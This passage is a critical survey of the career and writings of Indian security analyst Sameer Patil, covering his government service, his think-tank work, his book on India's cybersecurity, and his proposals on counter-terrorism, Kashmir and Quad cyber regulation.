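# The career and published work of Sameer Patil, Indian security analyst

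## From government service to Gateway House

Sameer Patil, whom the World Economic Forum lists as Sameer Suryakant Patil, is an Indian analyst of national security and cybersecurity. He directs the Centre for Security, Strategy and Technology at the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a public policy think tank, and works from its Mumbai centre. Before that he spent roughly nine years at Gateway House, a smaller think tank in Mumbai, and earlier he worked for the Indian government at the National Security Council Secretariat (NSCS).

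### The three institutions

The NSCS is the staff of India's National Security Council, a group of senior ministers under the prime minister that advises on long-term security questions. The government created the council between December 1998 and April 1999, and at first turned an existing intelligence committee into the secretariat without adding staff. *The Evolution and Roles of India's National Security Council*, a paper by Nainar, describes a staff of civil servants and diplomats on short loan from their own services, along with some officials from outside the career services. They write policy papers for the National Security Adviser, coordinate between ministries and agencies, and join talks with foreign governments on subjects such as counter-terrorism. Nainar wrote the paper at ORF's American affiliate and thanks Patil for comments on a draft, so the account is not wholly independent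 of him.

Gateway House: Indian Council on Global Relations grew out of Manjeet Kripalani's time as a press fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York in 2006-07. She returned to Mumbai with a concept paper and took it to companies that earned more than 40 per cent of their income from exports, reasoning that they would care most about foreign policy. Gateway House gives 2009 as its founding year, but a study of Indian foreign policy think tanks by the German research institute GIGA (2018) gives 2011, perhaps because Gateway House obtained its tax-exempt status in March of that year. Its founding members include large firms such as the Mahindra Group and TVS Motor Company.

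ORF is older and much richer. Reliance Industries, one of India's largest conglomerates, started it in 1990 and still supplied 57 per cent of the 322 million rupees it received in 2017. About 4 per cent came from the Ministry of External Affairs. The MacArthur Foundation describes ORF as independent and nonpartisan in *Observer Research Foundation*, a page on its grants to the think tank.

Analysts at such think tanks publish commentary and research papers. GIGA found that Indian think tanks also help design particular policies, host conferences, pass on information from the government, and take part in informal diplomacy. This includes Track 1.5 dialogues, meetings between countries that mix serving officials with outside experts. GIGA cautions that visibility is not the same as influence, which is hard to measure, and this applies to any career of this kind.

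### Study and government service

Patil studied international relations at Jawaharlal Nehru University in New Delhi. Gateway House lists an M.A. and an M.Phil. The biography that the Australian bookseller Abbey's carries with his 2022 book, *Securing India in the Cyber Era*, adds a PhD from the same university and a Junior Research Fellowship from the University Grants Commission, the public body that funds Indian universities. Two of his later hosts also list the doctorate, in *Dr Sameer Patil* from the British defence institute RUSI and *Sameer Patil* from South Asian Voices, an online magazine on the region's security. None of these sources gives a year for any degree. Gateway House may have drafted its profile before he finished the PhD and never updated his degrees, though it did add an award from 2019.

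Sources differ in the detail they give about his government service. Gateway House describes him as an Assistant Director at the NSCS, in charge of the counter-terrorism and regional security desks. *Mr Sameer Patil*, an undated speaker's biography from AIDIA, an Asian diplomacy institute, says the same. Abbey's adds a third desk, for Kashmir. The Observer Research Foundation, his current employer, names the secretariat in *Sameer Patil* but not his post or desks.

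| Biography | Rank at the NSCS | Desks | India-US and India-UK intelligence dialogues | PhD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway House | Assistant Director | Counter-terrorism, regional security | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| AIDIA | Assistant Director | Counter-terrorism, regional security | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Abbey's | Not mentioned | Counter-terrorism, regional security, Kashmir | Took part in the "inaugural rounds" | Yes |
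| South Asian Voices | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Took part | Yes |
| RUSI | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Observer Research Foundation | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Title "Dr" only |

Only one biography, therefore, places Patil on the Kashmir desk. It may not contradict the others, since an official who covered regional security could well have handled Kashmir as part of that work, and Patil's first article for Gateway House was about Kashmir. But this is a guess about how the secretariat divided its work.

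After the attacks of 26 November 2008 in Mumbai, India opened formal intelligence dialogues with the United States and Britain. According to Abbey's, Patil attended the first rounds of both. South Asian Voices lists them among several "Track 1 and Track 1.5 dialogues" that he attended. Track 1 dialogues are talks between officials only. Neither source explains what he did there.

No biography gives the dates when he joined or left the NSCS. If he joined the dialogues as an official, he was working there at some point after November 2008, and by April 2013 he was writing for Gateway House. Secrecy does not obviously explain the missing dates, because at least one other former staff member gives his openly. The Wilson Center's *Venkateswaran Lokanathan* lists him at the secretariat from 2014 to 2020.

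All of this comes from employers, a bookseller and the hosts of events and articles. No official record of the appointment has surfaced. Organisations usually write such biographies from what the person sends them, so six that agree do not count as six separate confirmations. Still, Gateway House was already describing him as a former Assistant Director in May 2014, in *Lectures at Maharashtra Police Academy*, a notice about two days of classes on terrorism that he gave to police trainees in Nashik. It is reasonable to accept that he worked at the secretariat, but the details about desks and dialogues are less certain.

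### First years at Gateway House

The earliest dated evidence of Patil's work at Gateway House is two articles from April 2013, which appear in *Sameer Patil*, the think tank's running list of his work. In one, he called for a firm response to Chinese troops who had crossed the disputed border near Ladakh. In the other, *Bringing Kashmir back on the economic track* (2013), he discussed the unrest that followed the hanging of Afzal Guru, who had been convicted over the 2001 attack on India's parliament.

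Patil argued there that the separatists were losing influence. Kashmiris had begun to ignore calls for strikes because they feared for their livelihoods, with the summer tourist season about to start, and a local traders' body put the losses since the hanging at 45 billion rupees. He criticised the central government for refusing to discuss withdrawing the special powers of the armed forces and for leaving railway and electricity projects unfinished. He proposed that Indian companies train young Kashmiris and hire English-speaking graduates for hotels, call centres and transport, and argued that a sustained effort could "possibly reverse" the appeal of secession.

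The remedy is the weakest part of this short article. Patil gives no example of jobs having this effect, and he also reports that militants were driving elected village councillors out of office, which hiring by call centres would not stop. The proposal does suit an institute that aimed to involve Mumbai's companies in foreign policy.

His job title at that point is uncertain. A note on the 2013 article now lists him as Fellow and Director of the Center for International Security, but Gateway House called him an Associate Fellow, a more junior rank, through 2014, so it must have updated the note later. AIDIA also lists him as director, without a date. By November 2019, when he spoke at an Australian High Commission conference in New Delhi, Gateway House's *Geo-economic Conference 2019, New Delhi* (2019) lists him as a Fellow in its International Security Studies Programme.

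Patil began writing about cybersecurity early in his career. Patil (2014), in *Not the next Stuxnet victim*, an article for the newspaper *The Pioneer*, warned that India's critical infrastructure (systems such as power plants, pipelines and telecoms whose failure would harm the whole country) was vulnerable to an attack like Stuxnet, the malicious software that had damaged Iran's nuclear programme. In June 2014, according to Gateway House's summary, he attributed this vulnerability more specifically to outdated control systems in Indian pipelines, dams and steel plants. The same month he called for a privacy law to accompany India's new domestic surveillance system. By February 2016, after a cyberattack on Ukraine's power grids, he judged that the militarisation of cyberspace looked complete, according to Gateway House.

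None of the biographies links this interest to his government job. According to Nainar, the NSCS set up its cybersecurity wing only around October 2012. That was about six months before Patil's first Gateway House articles.

### The case for a National Counter Terrorism Centre

Patil made his fullest argument from these years in *Counter-terrorism and federalism* (2014), written for Gateway House on the subject he had handled in government. It defends a plan that the central government had already shelved.

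The plan for a National Counter Terrorism Centre (NCTC) went back to the Mumbai attacks. Within weeks of the attacks, Parliament approved a National Investigation Agency to investigate terrorism, and the government revived the Multi-Agency Centre, an Intelligence Bureau unit through which security agencies share information. The home minister, P. Chidambaram, intended to merge the two into the NCTC, which would follow the American model and would gather intelligence, investigate and carry out operations. An executive order created the NCTC on paper in February 2012.

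Several states objected, including Gujarat, West Bengal, Tamil Nadu and Bihar. India's constitution assigns "police" and "public order" to the states, and they pointed to two clauses of the order. Clause 3.2, together with a section of India's main anti-terrorism statute, let the centre's officers arrest suspects and carry out operations in a state without first asking the state's government. Clause 3.5 let them demand documents, transcripts and "cyber information" from any agency. The states also complained that nobody had consulted them. Chidambaram called their chief ministers to a meeting in May 2012 but failed to persuade the critics.

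Narendra Modi, then chief minister of Gujarat, was one of the loudest critics of the NCTC. *CM questions UPA Government's motive behind creation of NCTC*, on narendramodi.in, records his demand that the government withdraw the order, which he said damaged the federal structure and the trust between New Delhi and the states. Outlook's *National Confusion on Terror by Centre* raised a stricter legal objection, that only a constitutional amendment could enlarge the central government's powers in this area, not an executive order, ordinary law or consultation.

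Patil took the states' distrust seriously. He wrote that ruling parties at both levels had used intelligence agencies to spy on and harass opponents, and that the security services faced allegations of bias against minorities and of human rights abuses. He added that past central governments had freely used their emergency powers to interfere in the states. He also faulted Chidambaram's plan, which borrowed from the United States, for overlooking the role of the American states, which feed intelligence to the national centre through offices called "fusion centres".

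He nevertheless called the NCTC "a necessary step". The Intelligence Bureau, India's lead counter-terrorism agency, has no legal power to investigate an offence, arrest anyone or prosecute. Other agencies do some counter-terrorism alongside their main work, but each protects its own jurisdiction, so cooperation depends on whether particular officials get along. The state police forces are too small to make up for this. Patil cited 143 officers for every 100,000 people in India, against 559 in Italy. The police also have few informants in sensitive neighbourhoods, and poor coordination between states had hampered important operations. One agency with real powers could collect the intelligence, analyse it, pass it on and coordinate the response.

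Patil answers the federal objection by saying that the central government and the states should share the responsibility. Alongside the NCTC, he wanted better intelligence gathering, police reform and a quicker official response to attacks. This is a good argument that India needed a coordinator, but a much weaker one for the two clauses the states had attacked. He does not propose rewriting either clause, requiring a state's consent before an arrest, or setting up an Indian version of the fusion centres whose absence he had noticed. He observes that control of the police does not guarantee the states a real say in security, because the constitution puts the "Defence of India" on the central government's list of powers and gives that government emergency powers to intervene in a state. That explains why the states are weak in practice, but he does not discuss whether the NCTC would need a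 constitutional amendment. The figures on police numbers support hiring more state police at least as well as they support a new central agency.

The timing was also awkward, because Modi, who had campaigned against the NCTC, had become prime minister a few months earlier and would now decide whether to revive it. Patil names Gujarat among the opponents but does not pursue the matter. The Lok Sabha's *Setting up of NCTC and NATGRID* (2014) records that the opposition member Shashi Tharoor asked the Home Ministry where the plan stood on 22 July 2014, three weeks before the article. The Government of India's *National Counterterrorism Policy & Strategy* (2026) still relies on the Multi-Agency Centre, which Chidambaram had meant to absorb into the NCTC.

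### Europe, Australia and the end of the Gateway House years

In 2016 Gateway House and the Istituto Affari Internazionali (IAI), a research institute in Rome, won European Union funding for a joint project on EU-India security relations. The project ran from June to December. According to IAI's *Moving forward the EU-India Security Dialogue*, the two teams researched their topics separately, commented on each other's papers, and held meetings in Mumbai and Rome before presenting a final report to policymakers in Brussels.

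The papers became a 172-page book, *Moving Forward EU-India Relations* (Casarini, Benaglia and Patil, 2017). It has an Indian and a European chapter on each of four topics: maritime security, cybersecurity and data protection, space, and defence cooperation. Patil wrote two of the Indian chapters with Purvaja Modak, Kunal Kulkarni and Aditya Phatak. Their cyber chapter covers threats from non-state actors, the effect of EU export controls on technology with both civilian and military uses, and the two sides' differences over data protection. The defence chapter contrasts the "little convergence" in the formal EU-India partnership with India's stronger ties to individual European governments, then discusses the opportunities and obstacles for European firms in India's arms market. Both chapters end with policy recommendations. The EU funded the work as public diplomacy, so the contributors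 were always likely to look for areas of agreement.

While at Gateway House, Patil also took part in Track 1.5 dialogues with Canada and, on cyber questions, with Britain, according to Abbey's. He is a dissertation advisor at the Naval War College in Goa, which trains Indian officers, but no biography gives the year he started.

Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade awarded Patil a Canberra Fellowship in 2019, which consisted of a visit from 25 May to 2 June. Gateway House's *Canberra Fellowships Program* mentions a meeting with Caroline Millar, then the deputy secretary for national security in the Australian prime minister's department, and talks on Indian defence policy at three think tanks, including the Australian Strategic Policy Institute.

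He left Gateway House for ORF in or around early 2022. The last articles on his Gateway House profile discuss India's budget for 2022-23 and China's defence budget for 2022. South Asian Voices describes him as a Senior Fellow at ORF beside an article on the Taliban's first six months in power, a period that ended in February 2022. The magazine may have revised that description later, so the exact month of the move is uncertain.

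## The book Securing India in the Cyber Era

Patil's years of writing on cybersecurity at Gateway House led to a 94-page book, *Securing India in the Cyber Era* (Patil, 2022). Its six chapters cover the geopolitics of cyberspace, India's vulnerabilities and responses, critical infrastructure, digital payments, the deep web and cyber diplomacy. Routledge published it in a series called The Gateway House Guide to India in the 2020s. The copyright date is 2022, but the bookseller Books Express dates the hardback to 13 September 2021 and the British Library lists the book under 2021. Patil wrote at least the opening chapter during the pandemic and treats 2020 there as the present year. He also covered most of the book's subjects in articles, some with co-authors.

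### States as attackers

*Securing India in the Cyber Era* opens with the claim that governments exploit one another's dependence on digital technology. They break into networks to steal data or disrupt essential services, and all the major powers have units that look for their rivals' weak points. Patil argues that the pandemic made this worse, because attackers targeted hospitals and drug companies while governments were busy with the emergency.

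His lead example comes from December 2020, when hackers stole the tools that the American security firm FireEye used to test its clients' defences. Breaches at several US government departments followed, and American officials blamed Russia. Patil then gives a table of major incidents outside India since 2007. It starts with Estonia, where attackers disabled the websites of the government, political parties, news organisations and banks by flooding them with traffic. He thinks the attack did little damage but showed how much a country suffers when its internet services fail. In 2012 an attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco erased data from 30,000 computers. In 2016 hackers tried to move 951 million dollars out of Bangladesh Bank's account in New York through SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international transfers. They got 101 million, of which the bank had recovered 38 million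 by the time Patil wrote.

Only some of these attacks support Patil's claim that they show how closely geopolitical rivalry and cyber warfare have become interwoven. The table names no government behind the theft of card data from about 40 million customers of the retailer Target, or behind the raid on the Mt. Gox bitcoin exchange. Patil himself describes Carbanak, which stole at least 300 million dollars from more than 100 banks, as a criminal gang. The entry on Ukraine's power companies also contains mistakes. It dates the attack to 2016, although Patil elsewhere dates it to December 2015, and labels it a flood of traffic, although the same entry describes hackers getting inside the companies' networks.

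The chapter is better on why attackers so often escape blame. They route an attack through servers in several countries, which makes it hard to trace. The United States had made progress by "naming and shaming" suspects, but proving that a government was complicit remained difficult. In 2018, for example, its Justice Department charged a programmer from the Lazarus group, a North Korean hacking syndicate, over the Bangladesh Bank theft and other attacks. Patil adds that states had no agreed rules for their behaviour in cyberspace, and then discusses the international efforts to write some, which he calls "ever-elusive".

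### India's defences and hackers in Pakistan

The second chapter moves to India, which had the world's second-largest number of internet users and a growing cybercrime problem. Patil thought the government's response was working. His main evidence, given in *Indian cyber resilience in the Indo-Pacific* (2022), a Gateway House article that draws on the book, was India's climb from 47th to 10th in the Global Cybersecurity Index, which a United Nations agency compiles. Citing the book, he attributes the climb to steady work on core digital infrastructure, the protection of citizens' data and forensic skills. He also credits the National Cyber Security Coordinator, a post created in 2015, with improving coordination between agencies. As a result, he says, India had prevented any large disruptive attack like those on Estonia and Georgia.

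This relies heavily on the index, which scores a country's laws, institutions and training. A high rank is weak evidence that those measures keep attackers out. Rank is also a poor guide to a country's power in cyberspace, since China ranked 33rd and Patil's 2022 article calls it the leading malicious state in the region.

He relied on the same ranking in *Pakistan is India's new cybersecurity headache* (2021), written for Gateway House with the economist Aditya Bhan. The article begins with an August 2021 report by the American firm Black Lotus Labs that malicious software from Pakistan, ReverseRat 2.0, had targeted Indian officials. The software arrived with a forged invitation to a United Nations meeting on organised crime. Once installed, it could take photographs through the computer's webcam and copy files from any USB device plugged in. An earlier version had targeted India's power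 sector and government departments two months before. The article also discusses APT36, which it describes as a group backed by the Pakistani state and active since 2016. The group sent emails that appeared to come from the Indian government and used romantic approaches to get secrets from military staff.

Patil and Bhan conclude from these cases that Pakistani hackers had moved beyond defacing Indian websites, a tactic the pair consider little more than a nuisance. They connect the change to Pakistan's new cybersecurity policy, under which the country treats a cyberattack on any Pakistani establishment as an assault on its sovereignty and promises unspecified retaliation. They think Pakistan probably left the threat vague on purpose, to keep its options open.

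The cases are good evidence of spying but weaker evidence of a threat to critical infrastructure, because Patil and Bhan describe no disruption and concede that nobody yet knew what ReverseRat 2.0 had achieved. Their argument about China is weaker still. They call Pakistan China's "client state", but acknowledge that they have no material evidence that Pakistan spread propaganda against India at China's request, and only "suspicions" that hackers from the two countries worked together. Their most solid evidence is an 820-kilometre fibre-optic line from Rawalpindi to the Chinese border, which proves cooperation on telecoms.

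The remedies the article lists are mostly measures India was already taking, few of which would stop an official from opening a forged invitation. The government had created a Defence Cyber Agency and was rewriting its 2013 cybersecurity policy as a more proactive strategy, and universities had begun to teach cyber forensics.

### Critical infrastructure

The third chapter covers critical infrastructure, which had concerned Patil since his 2014 warning about Stuxnet. A few months before the book appeared, he returned to the subject in a Hindustan Times article, *Cyber attacks on critical infrastructure* (2021). Criminals had just crippled Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45 per cent of the fuel consumed on the American east coast, and Patil asked whether India was ready for such an attack.

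Patil draws on several Indian cases. Stuxnet infected between 10,000 and 80,000 computers in India, more than in any country except Iran and Indonesia. The upper figure looks far too high, since Patil puts the world total at just "over 100,000". If India had 80,000 infections and Iran and Indonesia each had more, the total would exceed 240,000. In September 2019 malware entered the administrative network of the Kudankulam nuclear plant in Tamil Nadu. Its makers had reportedly designed it for that target, which suggested a deliberate attack, though Patil does not claim that it reached the reactor controls.

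The most serious case is RedEcho, a group with links to China that targeted Indian power companies, ports and railways during the border stand-off in Ladakh. Patil writes that this attack "can be blamed" for the huge power cut in Mumbai in October 2020, but he gives no evidence for the connection. The claim is also hard to reconcile with his statement a year later that India had prevented any large-scale disruptive attack, since a blackout of Mumbai by hackers would have been one.

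The Indian government set up the National Critical Information Infrastructure Protection Centre in 2014 to protect such facilities. It writes security guidelines for operators and alerts them to threats. Separate emergency response teams pass on information about incidents in thermal power, hydropower and electricity transmission. But according to Patil, operators would not disclose their weaknesses because they feared losing an edge over their rivals, so they quietly patched their systems after each attack. Regulators complained that this was short-sighted when a hostile state might be planning a concerted campaign.

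Patil proposed a public-private partnership with common security standards, strict audits and a framework for reporting incidents. He had made similar proposals in 2014, calling for more partnerships, real-time sharing of warnings and standards for industrial control systems in every sector. A partnership needs the openness that he says companies lacked. Audits and compulsory reporting might overcome their reluctance, but the 2021 article does not say who would enforce them or what penalty a company would face for not reporting an incident.

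### Digital payments

He was firmer about banks, the subject of the fourth chapter. In *Growing cyber threats to India's digital payments* (2020), Patil and the Gateway House researcher Sagnik Chakraborty proposed that the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, require data breaches to be reported. The article was based on a longer paper, Patil and Chakraborty (2019), and drew on interviews with banks, payment companies and security professionals.

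India had moved quickly from cash to digital payments, and the shift attracted thieves. Its instant payment system, the Unified Payments Interface, passed a billion transactions in October 2019. A 2016 malware attack on Hitachi Payment Services cost 13 million rupees and forced 19 banks to replace more than three million debit cards. That year hackers also took 170 million dollars from Union Bank of India's foreign-exchange account, apparently after tricking employees, but the bank acted in time to recover it. Cosmos Bank fared worse when it was attacked in 2018. The methods used there suggested North Korean involvement, but India had not publicly blamed any state.

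People in the payments industry told Patil and Chakraborty that careless users and staff were the weakest link, since a convincing email or telephone call could get around good technical defences. They also found that banks had a centre for reporting threats, but mobile wallet companies could only go to the local police, who rarely had the means to act. The government wanted a dedicated emergency response team for the financial sector, but many smaller banks had no security operations centre that could send it reports.

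Besides mandatory reporting, they recommended setting up the response team faster, teaching safer habits, and creating a platform where the whole industry could share information about attacks. They also recommended that India negotiate with other countries for quicker access to data for criminal investigations, and start attributing attacks publicly, with technical evidence. Most of these recommendations follow from the weaknesses they found. The exception is a "consent dashboard" where customers could review or delete their data, which would help privacy but would not stop a thief who had fooled a bank employee. They also did not explain how small banks would pay for the monitoring those banks lacked.

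These breaches date from a time when skilled people did the hacking. In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its hacking ability, and let selected organisations use it to secure their software. Epoch AI, a research institute, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the model was a real advance in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. India's finance ministry held a meeting in response to the model, and an official advisory addressed how quickly attackers can exploit flaws. Faster exploitation gives banks and payment companies less time to repair a weakness once it is known, and makes slow reporting of the kind Patil and Chakraborty described more harmful.

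### The deep web

The fifth chapter covers the deep web, the part of the internet that search engines do not index, and especially the dark net, which people enter through software that hides their identity. Dark net markets sell drugs and other illegal goods. Gateway House's excerpt from *Securing India in the Cyber Era* (2022) describes India's response at three levels.

The first is policy, where India had passed laws against cybercrime and set up the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre. The Home Ministry had also opened a website for reporting cybercrimes against women and children, including child pornography. These were general measures, and the excerpt contains no explanation of how they would help identify an anonymous seller on the dark net.

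Patil turns next to policing. The Narcotics Control Bureau worked with other agencies against online drug smuggling after it intercepted the first few shipments, and states including Maharashtra, Delhi, Kerala and Telangana trained their officers. Patil says the large gap was in forensic skills. The Home Ministry's police research bureau had begun to look for tools to monitor the dark net, and he wanted the government to also create dedicated monitoring units. This is his most concrete proposal, but the excerpt has no figures for Indian cases, arrests or seizures to help judge how large those units should be.

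The third level is international cooperation, which investigators need because evidence and suspects are often in other countries. India had joined Operation Trance, an international effort against drugs sent by post and courier, and had raised the dark net in talks with other governments.

Patil then looks at how Western police had fared. The FBI closed the drug market Silk Road in 2013, and European agencies took down two more large markets in May 2019. The police also used a tactic he calls "lemonising", which destroys buyers' trust by exposing their supposedly anonymous transactions or by staging exit scams, in which a market takes its customers' money and disappears. But Silk Road 2.0 soon replaced the original, and when the police closed that too, successors appeared within hours, some of them selling child pornography, which Silk Road had refused to carry. Patil cites a United Nations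 study of people who had bought drugs on sites that later closed. More than half said the closures had not affected them, 15 per cent were deterred and 9 per cent stopped using such sites altogether.

Patil concludes that crackdowns are only "temporary setbacks" for the trade, yet he names cooperation with foreign police and building up India's own capacity as the two definite ways to fight it. He does not argue that these positions are compatible, but they are if the aim is to make the trade harder and riskier, and a tactic that changes the behaviour of even 15 per cent of buyers may be worthwhile. He also wants the police to work with cryptocurrency exchanges and with providers of virtual private networks (VPNs), services that hide a user's location. Exchanges often know who their customers are, but VPN companies sell privacy, and he does not say why they would help.

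### Cyber diplomacy

The last chapter is about India's cyber diplomacy. Patil had set out his view in an August 2018 article for Gateway House. United Nations talks on rules for cyberspace had collapsed the year before over how international law should apply, with the United States, Russia and China deeply divided. He thought India could speak for developing countries because it shared their need for open data flows and their fear of attack, and had long experience of arms control negotiations.

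His best example was a dispute over who should run the internet's address system. Russia and China wanted governments to control it, while the United States wanted companies, universities and civil society to have a say as well. India took the American side in 2015 and pressed the case within BRICS, its grouping with Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa. Patil says "this has worked", because BRICS declarations since then had called for all relevant parties to be involved. Countries give up little by signing such declarations, and he notes that the Chinese state still controlled the internet at home.

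In his 2022 article, Patil moved on to practical proposals for the Indo-Pacific. He argued that India should discuss with its neighbours what counts as a violation of sovereignty in cyberspace and when a state may defend itself. He also wanted India to run simulated attacks with Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Australia, starting with the financial sector. His boldest proposal was a Cyber Action Task Force that would share intelligence, write technical standards and include Taiwan. He modelled it on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in Paris, which sets standards against money laundering. The FATF can publicly list countries that fall short, which puts pressure on them through banks and investors. Patil does not give his task force a similar power, and Taiwan's membership would make it hard for governments that want good relations with Beijing to join.

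### Reviews

At least two journals reviewed the book. Lokendra Sharma's *Book review* (2023) ran to four pages in the Journal of Asian Security and International Affairs. Abhimanyu Ghosh's review of *Securing India in the Cyber Era* (2022) shares Patil's premise that cyberspace has become the most prominent arena for geopolitical rivalry, but Ghosh makes a stronger claim about crime, writing that online criminal gangs operate "mostly with state patronage". In his 2022 article, Patil claims only that states occasionally support them. His table of incidents fits this more cautious view, since it links the Lazarus group to North Korea but lists no state sponsor for Carbanak, which stole more from banks than any other group in the table.

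## Work at the Observer Research Foundation since 2022

### Posts and advisory boards

Patil started at ORF as a Senior Fellow and still had that title in October 2023. At some point he became deputy director of ORF's Mumbai centre. The evidence is a RUSI profile headed "Deputy Director, ORF Mumbai", although its text gives his present post as centre director. RUSI probably updated the text after a promotion and forgot the heading, but he may have held both posts at once. The earliest dated text that calls him centre director is from 22 July 2025. No source gives the date of either appointment.

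By July 2025 he also sat on the World Economic Forum's Global Future Council on Cybersecurity, an advisory group of experts, and on the advisory board of RUSI's Global Partnership for Responsible Cyber Behaviour, which studies how states should act in cyberspace. According to Aspen Digital, an American technology policy programme, he advised a member of India's parliament on a private member's bill about "cyber hygiene and digital civics". Such bills come from members outside the government and rarely become law.

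According to ORF, Patil co-edited *The Making of a Global Bharat*, which Har-Anand published in 2024. Bharat is the Hindi name for India.

### Militants in Kashmir

In October 2023, Patil and Ayjaz Wani, another ORF fellow, wrote *Changing dynamics of counterterrorism in Kashmir* for the foundation after a seven-day battle in the forests of Anantnag district killed three senior security officials and others. Kashmir had also been the subject of one of Patil's first Gateway House articles.

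Patil and Wani argue that the security forces had made Kashmir's towns too dangerous for militants, who moved into dense forest, especially around the Pir Panjal mountains near the border with Pakistan. Twenty-six soldiers had died there in three years. Meanwhile, fewer Kashmiris were joining militant groups, which gained 143 recruits in 2019 but only 25 in the first nine months of 2023. Patil and Wani conclude that Pakistan was sending its own fighters to sustain the insurgency and hiding its role behind new groups such as The Resistance Front, which they call fronts for older organisations.

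The figures come from the Indian security forces, and Patil and Wani handle some of them carelessly. They say foreigners made up 43 per cent of the militants killed in 2022, but 57 Pakistanis out of 187 is 30 per cent. They seem to have divided the 57 by the 130 locals. The trend they describe still holds, since 42 of the 53 militants killed by late September 2023 were Pakistani. The move to the mountains is less clear, because 56 of the 81 militants still active were in South Kashmir.

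In 2013 Patil wanted Indian companies to create jobs for young Kashmiris. Ten years later he and Wani did not mention jobs, and asked instead for better technology and action against disinformation in the media. The change makes sense if most of the fighters come from Pakistan. But their description of a valley returning to normal no longer held after April 2025, when militants attacked Pahalgam, also in Anantnag district. Within weeks India and Pakistan were exchanging missiles.

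### Aligning the Quad's cybersecurity rules

Patil's fullest argument from his ORF years is about the Quad, the grouping of Australia, India, Japan and the United States. In *Strengthening the Quad's Regulatory Diplomacy on Cybersecurity*, Patil, Sarma and Chandola (2025) call for "regulatory harmonisation", in which the four governments would reduce the differences between their cybersecurity rules and sign reciprocity agreements. The "regulatory diplomacy" in the title refers to the negotiations that would achieve this.

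They choose rules that define which services count as critical infrastructure and how operators must protect them, and rules that set how quickly an organisation must report a cyber incident.

| Country | Critical sectors | Deadline to report an incident | Deadline to report a ransom payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 11 | 12 hours if critical, otherwise 72 hours | 72 hours |
| India | 7 | 6 hours | None listed |
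| Japan | 15 | No general duty; 3 to 5 days for a breach of personal data | None listed |
| United States | 16 | 72 hours | 24 hours |

All four countries count communications, energy, finance, healthcare and transport as critical, but their lists otherwise differ. For example, Australia includes universities and space technology, and the United States includes dams.

Patil and colleagues argue that a company working in all four countries spends money on paperwork that it could spend on security, and may be unable to obey one country's law without breaking another's. Comparable reports would also help governments recognise the same attacker's methods. Two figures in the monograph support the case for comparable reports, though the three authors do not use them for it. India's emergency response team handled 1,592,917 incidents in 2023, while Australia's signals intelligence agency responded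 to just over 1,100 in 2023-24, so the two agencies cannot be counting the same thing.

Their remedy starts with a shared system for classifying incidents by risk, aim, technique and sector. The four governments would then agree on reporting deadlines and work with operators and regulators to write common standards for critical infrastructure. They could adopt or adapt the cybersecurity framework of America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They would also hold joint exercises that simulate attacks. An expert panel, which the Quad's existing group of senior cyber officials could appoint, would work out where agreement is possible and draw up a phased plan.

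The monograph does not settle on a reporting deadline. Agreeing on one would be the hardest part of the negotiation, because India would have to relax its six-hour rule or the others would have to tighten theirs, and Japan would have to create a general duty to report. Patil and his colleagues present the American reporting law as an example for the others, which suggests a 72-hour deadline, but they do not say that India should give up its stricter rule. India's own deadlines also vary by sector. Banks must report to the central bank within two to six hours, while power companies have 24 hours to report sabotage of systems the government has designated as protected.

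They also propose that the Quad issue joint warnings that describe an attack in technical terms without naming the attacker. This is a retreat from 2020, when Patil and Chakraborty wanted India to start attributing attacks publicly. India has still not publicly blamed Chinese state hackers for attacks on its infrastructure, so it is more likely to sign a warning that names nobody, though such a warning would not publicly embarrass the attacker.

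Such warnings would also avoid one of the dangers that Scholz (2022) identified in *Quad Vadis?*. In Scholz's scenario, a Quad member under attack asks its partners to blame the culprit, then loses trust in them when they wait for more forensic evidence. ORF published the paper and Patil commented on drafts, so Scholz is not a fully independent critic.

Two of Scholz's four risks come from inside the Quad. One is that its members will put their effort into other partnerships. The United States already has the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and AUKUS, its defence pact with Australia and Britain, and Scholz thought India might turn to other partners too. The monograph has no real answer to this, because a government that loses interest can easily neglect expert panels and joint exercises. Scholz's own solution, a promise to help any member that suffers a cyberattack, would bind the four members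 more tightly.

The other internal risk is conflict over large technology companies. Scholz cites disputes about data and online speech, and an Indian police raid on Twitter's office in New Delhi. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that the four countries protect and share data differently, but they discuss technology companies mostly as businesses that would save money under simpler rules. This conflict matters less for their subject, since governments that disagree about online speech can still agree on how quickly a hospital should report an attack.

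The monograph treats such differences as more serious than Patil did in an article from his last months at Gateway House, where he called them "minor" compared with China's behaviour. His example was data localisation, India's preference for keeping data on servers inside the country. He wanted the Quad to base its response to China on "shared democratic values".

Ten days after ORF put the monograph online, the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published a paper that casts doubt on that approach. In *Interpreting India's Cyber Statecraft*, Devanny and Laudrain (2025) advise Western governments to appeal to the interests they share with India rather than to shared values. They believe that India cooperates more readily when it sees an advantage at home, and holds back when it wants to keep its freedom of action. They support this view with examples but do not test it statistically.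 India has stayed out of two Western-led efforts to regulate commercial spyware, for instance, and they suggest that one reason may be its reluctance to join projects it did not help to shape.

The monograph does fairly well by this standard, because its argument rests mainly on lower costs and better security. However, the clearest savings go to multinational companies, and Patil and colleagues say less about what the Indian government would gain. An American framework could meet the same resistance as the spyware agreements, so a standard that India helped to write would have a better chance. Russia is a further difficulty. Patil and colleagues accuse it of letting ransomware gangs go unpunished, while Devanny and Laudrain describe it as a strategic partner of India. Yet the monograph covers only China in its discussion of relationships that could obstruct the Quad.

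They also state as fact that breaches of India's power grid caused the Mumbai blackout of October 2020. Patil had offered no evidence for this link in 2021. Scholz reports that local authorities blamed malicious software, which supports part of the claim but does not show who was responsible.

### Deepfakes and disinformation

ORF Middle East, the Observer Research Foundation's regional branch, lists the effect of emerging technologies on warfare among Patil's subjects, and most of his writing on AI is about that effect. In August 2023 he and Shourya Gouri, an ORF intern, wrote *Deep fake, disinformation, and deception* for ORF. A deepfake is a video, recording or image made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen.

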